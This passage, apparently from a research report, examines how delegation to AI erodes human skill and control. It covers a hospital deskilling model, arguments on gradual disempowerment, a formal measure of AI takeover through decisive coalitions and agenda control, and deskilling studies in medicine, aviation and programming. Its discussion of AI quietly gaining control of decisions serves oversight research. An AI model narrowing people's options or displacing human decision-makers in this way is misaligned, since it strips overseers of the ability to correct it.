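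Rival states have sometimes escaped this kind of trap by treaty, but a treaty on human control would be hard to enforce. Nuclear agreements rest on things inspectors can measure. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no equivalent test for AI. An inspector could count the officers in a command centre, but could not tell whether they read what they approve. Talks also take years, and the technology changes in the meantime.

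The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence from the programmers' logs. Strategies and incentives give states a motive to remove human decisions, but they do not show that any state has removed one because a rival did so first.

### Reorganisation that makes reversal costly

A user can put Claude Code back into manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. Going back is harder for an organisation that has arranged its work on the assumption that nobody will. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has them return finished code changes for review by morning, according to Anthropic. If Nuro wanted a person to approve each action again, it would have to hire a night shift or give up the overnight work. Another customer, Garner Health, made the automatic review the default for all 550 of its employees. These examples are success stories from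 the product's seller, so they illustrate the kinds of changes organisations make but not how common those changes are.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) explains that sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others can lock in a choice even if it was never technically the best. Railways are the standard example. Britain settled its "gauge war" over track width by an Act of Parliament in 1846, and the Civil War helped to impose a single gauge in the United States, which had used more than twenty. After that, a company that preferred another width would have had to replace its track and engines and find another railway to connect with.

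A hospital that stopped training radiologists could end up in the same position. If the neighbouring hospitals had also stopped, it would have nobody to hire.

### A model of skill loss

Unlike the other mechanisms, skill loss makes people less capable relative to the machine. Even an organisation with no rivals, plenty of time and no great trust in machines could hand over every decision, because the case for doing so grows stronger each year as its people lose skill.

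In a small model with invented numbers, practised doctors are right in 95% of cases and a machine in 90%. The hospital values the saving from delegating a case as much as 4 percentage points of accuracy. The machine is therefore worth 94 to the hospital and a doctor 95, so the hospital delegates no cases. Then several doctors leave, and the hospital has to give a fifth of its cases to the machine.

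The doctors' skill depends on practice. If x is the share of cases they still handle, their accuracy moves towards 70 + 25x and covers half the remaining distance each year:

new accuracy = ½ × old accuracy + ½ × (70 + 25x).

With x at 0.8, their accuracy falls toward 90, dropping from 95 to 92.5 by the end of the first year. The machine is still at 94, so the hospital does better on each case by delegating, even if it can now hire again. Suppose it moves another fifth of the cases to the machine every year.

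| Year | Cases doctors handle | Doctors' accuracy at year's end | Machine's accuracy plus saving | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.0 | 94 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 92.5 | 94 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 88.8 | 94 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 84.4 | 94 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 79.7 | 94 | 87.9 |
| 5 | 0% | 74.8 | 94 | 90.0 |

By the fifth year the machine handles every case. The hospital gets 90% accuracy plus its saving, for a total value of 94, one point less than at the start. It did considerably worse in the years between. From year 2 to year 4 its overall accuracy was lower than the machine's alone, because the doctors still handled some cases and had become worse at them. A manager who checked the figures in year 3 would correctly conclude that the doctors' cases were lowering the average, and might give the machine the rest at once.

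The change does not reverse by itself, because taking back a few cases never improves results. Doctors who handle a fifth of the cases can sustain an accuracy of only 75%. To sustain 94%, they need at least 96% of the cases, so the hospital would have to take back nearly everything at once. If it did so after year 5, the doctors would need five years to become worth more than the machine again. Even if each year's results are calculated using the accuracy the doctors reach by the end of that year, the hospital would need about 20 years to make up for the bad results of the first few. If it took everything back after year 1 instead, the doctors would overtake the machine in the second year.

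The outcome depends heavily on the numbers. If the saving were worth less than 2.5 points, the doctors at 92.5 would still be the better choice after the shortage, and the cases would return to them. The cases would also return if doctors who stopped practising entirely lost fewer than 10 points in the long run, instead of 25. If skill declines smoothly through the year, it drops below 94 after about four months, so a shortage that ended sooner would do no lasting damage. The rate at which experts really lose skill has to be measured.

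The model also assumes that the hospital looks only at the current year, whereas a manager who knew the formula would bring the cases back as soon as the shortage ended. It assumes, too, that all cases are alike. If the hospital delegated only the easy ones and doctors kept practicing on the hard ones, their skill might hardly fall.

The least realistic assumption is that the machine never improves. If its accuracy rose to 92%, it would be worth 96 to the hospital, which would then delegate everything even without a shortage and, by its own reckoning, be right to do so. When machines improve quickly, an organisation that slides into delegation too early may find a few years later that it would have delegated by then anyway.

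### The argument about whole societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve human interests fairly well at present, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. In their view, people keep the systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need them. A government funded by taxes needs citizens who work, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Many states that live on oil revenue are less responsive to their citizens, which gives this view some support.

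Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaces human work and thought, the economy, culture and the state will no longer depend on people, and people's deliberate control over them will weaken too. A voter, for example, has less influence over a state that could run without her. AI would also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, for example by making media more addictive. They also argue that problems in one system spread to the others, because money influences laws, and culture influences what people buy and how they vote. They conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to affect their own future, and might even die out, without any AI seizing power.

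The premises are more convincing as an account of how human influence could weaken than as an argument that people would permanently lose all of it. The online post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds little argument that this would happen to everyone if AI systems did what their owners wanted, since somebody would still own or command the machines. On this view, the danger is either AI that pursues its own goals or a small group of people with far too much power, both familiar worries.

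An AI working for a ministry might serve the ministry rather than the minister. Similarly, British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. The monarchy kept its formal authority for centuries after losing its real authority. But the comparison also counts against the idea that control would pass unnoticed, because English kings lost their power in open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled abroad.

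In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, above all resistance. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects today's threatened workers to organise better than the machine-breakers did, because many of them are highly skilled professionals. He also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate it so differently. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a social upheaval that redirects AI's development, which he calls a "social singularity".

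The critique makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that people would keep control. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also accepts that the decline could stay gradual for a long time before unrest broke out. If skills and institutions decayed in the meantime, the rebels might be unable to run what they took back.

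Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have replied to Jedlička, but part of an answer follows from their premises. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Hollywood writers had bargaining power in 2023 because the studios could not make programmes without them. A studio with good enough AI could have waited out the strike. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that security forces equipped with AI could put down a revolt, as Jedlička notes. So resistance is most likely to succeed early, while people are still needed. But people have little to organise against at that stage, because the early steps are small and mostly convenient.

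### Measuring who decides

Detecting such a shift requires measuring who makes decisions. RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux propose a way to do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever its members all agree, the whole group does what they want. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

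On a panel of three doctors who decide by majority, any two form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all human. If a hospital replaces one doctor with an AI, only one of these coalitions is still all human. If it replaces a second doctor, none is, and the two AIs can outvote the remaining doctor. If the AIs are copies of the same model and always agree, they decide every case. The smallest decisive coalition has two members throughout, so tracking only its size would miss the change.

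Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways people can lose influence. An organisation can remove people from a decision, or it can add AIs to the group that decides. The replacements on the doctors' panel do both. In the third way, agenda control, people keep their votes but an AI chooses the options. Suppose an AI reviews 20 possible treatments and shows three of them to an all-human panel. The doctors cast every vote, but they never see the 17 treatments the AI ruled out. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

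The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This can happen without machines being in charge. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and a human dictator is a coalition of one. The measure therefore makes sense only if we know who is in the coalition. Membership also distinguishes a takeover by machines from a concentration of power among people.

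The mathematics also doesn't establish that the end state would be permanent. To argue that it would be, Boudreaux relies on claims about the world: AIs in control might not return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AIs from many organisations at once would be costly and complicated. These claims are plausible, but critics of gradual disempowerment dispute them, and a formal model that assumes them can't settle that dispute.

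It is also hard to work out which coalitions are decisive in practice. A radiologist who has to sign every report is formally a member of every decisive coalition, even if she only rubber-stamps what the software writes. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's remit is. On its own, a low override count could reflect either careful agreement or inattention. Planting dangerous commands among the coding agent's requests avoided this problem, and a hospital could similarly insert a few known errors into the reports it asks radiologists to sign.

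### Harmful handover and ordinary division of labour

People have always left decisions to others. Few city-dwellers could grow their own food, and hardly any patients could check a surgeon's work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, accepts that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, but says it becomes one if, for example, the user ends up with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically her own. The paper adds that competition could spread the harm by favouring work that people produce more cheaply or capably with AI, even if it reflects human values less well.

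A patient who trusts a surgeon is protected even if she knows nothing about surgery, because other surgeons can judge the operation and she can sue. Handing over protein structure prediction was fairly safe for a similar reason, since a laboratory can still show by experiment that a prediction is wrong. By year 5, the hospital in the model can't rely on its own doctors to check the machine, because they make more mistakes than it does. The hospital would have to follow up its patients to find out how well the machine was doing.

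Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The hospital could have done so fairly easily after one year but not after five. The difference would matter most if the machine became unavailable, because the hospital would then depend on doctors who were right three times out of four instead of 19 times out of 20.

It also matters who is harmed. The hospital gave up five points of accuracy for a saving worth four points, and it kept the saving while its patients suffered the additional errors. In an ordinary division of labour, people who are made worse off by an arrangement can usually refuse it, as a shopper can go to another baker.

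Perhaps the clearest sign of a harmful handover is that an organisation ends up with an arrangement it had good reason to reject at the start, even though the machine is no better and the organisation's aims are the same. The hospital first decided, correctly by its own standards, that delegation was not worthwhile. Five years later it had delegated everything, and the only change was that its doctors had become worse. If the machine had improved to 97%, the same handover would have been ordinary progress.

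By this standard, programmers who gave coding agents more freedom were mostly dividing labour in the ordinary way, since the agents improved greatly during the same months. Military planning is harder to classify. Fujimoto and Benz list how to tell augmentation from displacement as an open research problem. An armed force may go decades without a war that tests its plans, whereas a hospital can at least compare its diagnoses with what later happens to its patients.

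## Skill loss in experienced practitioners

The hospital model used invented numbers for how fast doctors lose skill, and real measurements are scarce. The best known comes from Poland, where experienced doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths in the months after they began using it than they had before. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the study shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities. AI use may have caused the decline, but other things also changed in those months.

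### What would count as proof

To show that a machine has deskilled practitioners, a researcher needs to measure their unaided performance on similar cases before they start using it and again afterwards. The researcher also needs a comparison group who never used the machine, because performance can change for unrelated reasons. Suppose radiologists with new software go from catching 90% of cancers unaided to catching 84%, while radiologists without it go from 90% to 87%, perhaps because budget cuts have left everyone with more scans to read. The software then accounts for only 3 of the 6 percentage points lost, but without the comparison group the researcher would attribute all 6 to it.

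Ideally, hospitals get the AI system in random order, since those that buy it early may differ from the rest. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this kind of randomised rollout. According to the paper, a simple before-and-after comparison can document a decline but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or cases, or from wider trends.

A trial registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* has a design close to this standard. Junior and expert lawyers draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, and repeat this three months later. Independent raters judge the work blind. None of the medical studies so far meets every condition.

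### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths, or polyps, as she pulls it back out. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless she removes them. The standard measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. The AI analyzes the video and marks possible polyps on the screen.

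Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

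Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. To see how much of this 6-point drop could be chance, take each rate p and number of colonoscopies n and calculate the standard error of the difference:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648] ≈ 0.023.

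The true drop probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 points (95% confidence interval). If there had been no real change, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The formula treats the 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, which they aren't quite, because the same 19 endoscopists did them all. Budzyń and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for some endoscopists finding more adenomas than others and adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the AI was introduced.

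The growths the doctors stopped detecting do not seem to have been the most dangerous ones. The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and they found six cancers before and eight after. These counts are too small to rule out a moderate change.

With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies (186 of 734), still below their unaided rate before they started using it. Either they had become worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The AI may not have been helping, since the 3-point difference between colonoscopies with and without it in those months has an interval, by the same formula, from about −1.5 to 7.5, which includes zero.

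### Other explanations for the drop

Patients were slightly younger after the AI arrived, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. The lower age should have reduced it, and age matters more than sex, since the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. The regression adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients at 60, so it treated a patient of 61 like one of 85. The researchers also did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of patients.

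The doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, not counting the first 100 at each centre. Doctors with that many more patients might look less carefully at each one. The time they spent withdrawing the camera would show whether they did, but the study had no data on this, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Zhou also notes that the overall detection rate was low by the standards of the United States, where the target is 35%, so the result might not apply to endoscopists there.

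Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but say they compared short periods so that little else would have time to change, and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to get worse on their own in a few months. The Hospitalist quotes them as saying that a drop at several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". But using short periods does not rule out the effect of a sudden event such as the end of screening, which would have affected all four centres at once. A comparison group of Polish endoscopists without AI that winter would have helped settle the question, but the study did not have one.

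The five women among the 19 endoscopists also accounted for about two-thirds of the drop, measured against what each group would have found at its old rate. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest. Perhaps the best endoscopists had the most skill to lose, or perhaps their initial figures were partly luck and would have fallen anyway (regression to the mean).

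In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' (2025) *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their reply, the Polish team called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real. That description is fair because, although the drop is unlikely to be pure chance, the study cannot show that AI caused it.

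### Later colonoscopy studies

A longer study from Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 patients from the AI rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms, and tracked the doctors' adenoma detection from 2021 to 2023 using a running total of successes and failures. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre installed AI kept improving in their unaided colonoscopies. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

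This study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill, and these doctors might have improved even more without the AI.

The detection rate may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient in the group without AI. The letter suggests the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, an invasive cancer is usually large and hard to overlook, so it seems more likely that the two groups differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

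Norwegian researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory analysis of the tissue. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of the six did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either.

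For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a decline as large as the one in the Polish study, but not one about half that size. The Norwegian study also had no unexposed group. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results did not come from rival teams.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm might have worn off. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results, and in that case they had no reason to lose skill. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most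 of those late in their careers had stopped using such a system because its false alarms distracted them. Those in mid-career mostly treated it as a safety net.

The largest study is the only one with a comparison group. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 US veterans' facilities randomly chosen to receive AI with 97 that had not yet received it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The researchers had no record of which colonoscopies at the facilities with AI used it, so they could not tell whether the doctors there had become worse without it.

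The veterans' study does help with the Polish team's question about whether trials overstate the benefit of AI. In most trials, the same doctors work both with and without AI, and using it may make them worse without it. The comparison facilities in the veterans' study had no AI, so this could not have happened there, and AI still came out nearly 5 points ahead. But GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all of its facilities. It will then have no facilities without AI left to compare.

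*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence from medicine consists of that uncertain result and two studies that found no loss but could have missed a modest one.

### Accountants and airline pilots

Other occupations have relied on automation for much longer. In a 2018 case study, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American.

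Nobody had tested the accountants before they began using the system, and there was no comparison group. Accounting rules and staff also change over ten years, so some of the accountants may never have known the tasks well. But forgetting how to do a task is different from doing it slightly worse. A tired accountant might enter a wrong figure but would still know where to enter it. The case is good evidence that people can forget a procedure they no longer use, though it doesn't show how quickly this happens.

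Pilots' hand skills and thinking skills do not seem to decline together. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls aviation research the best-established template for what automation does to skill and describes the evidence from colonoscopy as contested.

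The experiment had no earlier measurements and no pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show that anyone's skill had declined. The thinking tasks may simply be harder. But a decline would fit with general research on skill retention. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of people who had stopped practising after training, and found that cognitive skills decayed more than physical ones.

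Hand skills can also decline. The Polish team's reply cites a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. This does not necessarily contradict Casner's result, because a pilot can fly less precisely and still fly safely. The difference is also not purely an effect of automation, because long-haul pilots make only a few landings a month and would get less practice even if they flew every one by hand.

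The thinking tasks are the closer comparison for AI that helps people find or diagnose things. An endoscopist could still steer the camera well but become worse at noticing a flat, pale growth at the edge of the picture.

### Why unaided performance drops

A practitioner may score lower without the machine because her skill has decayed, which is deskilling in the strict sense. She may instead have kept the skill but be paying less attention. Or she may be skilled and attentive but have habits suited to working with the machine, such as moving the camera quickly because she expects a box to appear around anything she passes.

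How a practitioner would recover depends on why her performance declined. Decayed skill should return only with practice, and slowly if she has forgotten a lot. Slack attention should recover almost at once if she has a reason to concentrate, such as knowing that a colleague will check her work. Habits should take longer to change than attention, because she has to notice them first, but less time than relearning a forgotten skill. They might never change if she has the machine again every other day.

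Skill decay is the least likely explanation for the Polish result, because the doctors largely kept practising without AI. They did 795 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 648 in the second, and the 648 exclude any that were among the first 100 at each centre. Doctors with 27 years of experience seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months while still searching for adenomas unaided about half the time.

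Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible. Some evidence from outside medicine supports an effect on motivation. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people suspended judgement in 35% of cases without AI but in only 1% when an AI's advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy made them suspend judgement more often and answer more accurately. The experimenters concluded that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity. But the reward worked about equally well with and without AI, so most of the gap remained. The questions were also designed to make the advice nearly always wrong, and nobody tested the participants after taking the AI away.

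Attention can also change much faster than skill. At a hospital in Montreal, doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three colonoscopies of the day but only 39.9% of later ones, according to *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Skill doesn't fade within a day, so the doctors had probably grown tired of the alerts. This 10-point difference is larger than the Polish drop, so a study of skill should compare colonoscopies done at similar times of day.

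The evidence for changed habits comes mainly from people who were using AI or expected to. An eye-tracking study cited by the Polish team found that endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking polyps. In a mammogram experiment the team also cites, people detected less when they expected AI support. After a trial in which AI did not improve detection, Ladabaum (2023) worried that doctors might unconsciously expose the bowel wall less thoroughly because they trusted the AI to ensure a good examination. If doctors keep these habits when they work without AI, they will detect fewer adenomas, even if they can still recognise every one they look at.

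Some new habits could be good. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people shift their attention to other parts, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist might spend less effort searching each frame and more on exposing folds that can conceal polyps. This would improve the examination while the AI was on and be a problem only when it was off. The Polish study did not measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel, so it cannot show whether they had shifted their attention in this way.

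### How quickly skills return

Hardly anyone has measured how long recovery takes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* lists it as an open question. The Norwegian study comes closest, because it measured doctors after they had stopped using AI, and it found no lasting loss. But a short loss could easily go unnoticed in its averages. The experienced doctors did about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If a doctor's detection rate was 6 percentage points lower for the first 20 and then returned to normal, the doctor's average for the phase would fall by only 0.7 points.

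Researchers could plot detection against the number of colonoscopies done since the AI was removed. If the problem were slack attention, detection would dip little or not at all once doctors knew they were on their own. If it were habit, detection would dip and then recover over perhaps a few dozen cases, and if skill had decayed, recovery would be slower. The AI would have to stay off throughout, because switching it on and off by date, as was done in Poland, would keep reviving the habits.

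People usually relearn something they have forgotten faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of syllables, waiting until he could no longer recite them, and timing how long he took to relearn them. A radiologist's skill is much more complicated than a list of syllables, so his figures do not show how many weeks she would need to regain it. But they suggest that the hospital in the model would recover sooner by bringing back its old doctors than by training new ones, provided the old ones had not retired.

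The hospital model assumed that doctors regain half of their lost accuracy each year. If inattention or habit caused the decline, doctors could take cases back from the software within weeks, and an early mistake about delegation would do little harm. But even a brief dip would matter in an emergency. If the software failed suddenly, that day's patients would be the doctors' first 20 cases without it, when their accuracy could still be reduced.

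## Beginners who never learn, and the supply of experts

A trainee radiologist who has worked with software since her first day has no earlier skill to regain, unlike an experienced radiologist whose skill has faded. Her hospital may not notice that she lacks the skill, because her reports have always been good. If most trainees are like her, the profession will run short of experts when the older ones retire. It could also run short if hospitals stop hiring trainees once software does their work.

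### Good work that hides poor learning

A beginner's work used to be reasonable evidence of her skill, because she could hardly have produced it without any. With AI, two trainees can hand in identical reports on a scan even though one studied it before looking at the AI's answer and the other copied the answer. Telling them apart would require testing them without the AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives a small example with logic puzzles. Participants could ask an AI for help in the second of three phases but not in the third. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker participants may have asked more often, which would explain part of the gap. Either way, an employer who judged those who asked for help by their AI-assisted results would have overrated them.

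*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for the same problem in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI. Among ordinary users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had made the teams for two big international contests, which prohibit AI. The study's explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to practise better rather than to avoid practising. If so, a profession could protect itself with similar tests, though it would have to supervise them closely.

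### A trial with software engineers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran. Half could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

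The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

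The AI group saved little time in return. They took about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for the group without AI, and chance could easily explain the difference. However, four people without AI ran out of time before finishing the second task. Some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

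| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

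Some people had the AI write everything and then asked questions about the code. Their work was much the same as that of people who didn't ask, and the questions took less than five extra minutes. But only two people did this, and anyone curious enough to ask might have learned more anyway. The trial randomised people's access to the AI, not how they used it, so the overall gap between those with and without access is much better evidence than the table's comparison of ways of using it.

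Participants took the quiz right after about half an hour of work, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would grow or disappear over months in a job. They also knew they should finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn than an engineer who expected to maintain the code for a year. However, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because people using agents don't have to think about what to ask. Anthropic sells such an agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

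Keeping the comparison group from using AI was hard. In the first pilot study, 35% of the group used it, and in the next about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

### School mathematics with two chatbots

Experienced programmers are beginners only in a narrow sense. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The students attended four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, they practised problems and then took an exam without help. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot that would give answers.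 The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those working alone, and students with the tutor solved 127% more. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had worked alone, and the tutor group scored about the same as they did. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked the open-chatbot group above the students working alone, the reverse of their order on the exam.

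Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the open chatbot as a "crutch". Because they assigned the two chatbots at random, their experiment is stronger evidence than the engineers' table that the form of help matters. But the tutor only prevented harm, since its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as students with a textbook but learned no more. Today's models are much better at mathematics, which might make them better tutors or more tempting to copy from.

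### Beginners who learned from AI

Other beginners have kept what they gained. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies during customer conversations. Workers resolved 15% more issues an hour on average with the AI. The least experienced gained most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. During occasional unexpected outages, workers still did better than they had before they got the AI, so they must have learned something from it.

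The laboratory experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. One study session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Part of the extra gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but some extra gain remained when the researchers excluded known cheaters.

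The results may conflict because people learn from explanations and hints but not from finished answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of these experiments, reports that the gains in the laboratory study were concentrated among students who had the AI explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which people who had used AI later did worse without it, mostly those who had asked it for solutions. In both cases people chose how to use the AI, so good learners may have asked better questions. Only the Turkish experiment avoids this problem, because the researchers decided what kind of help the students got.

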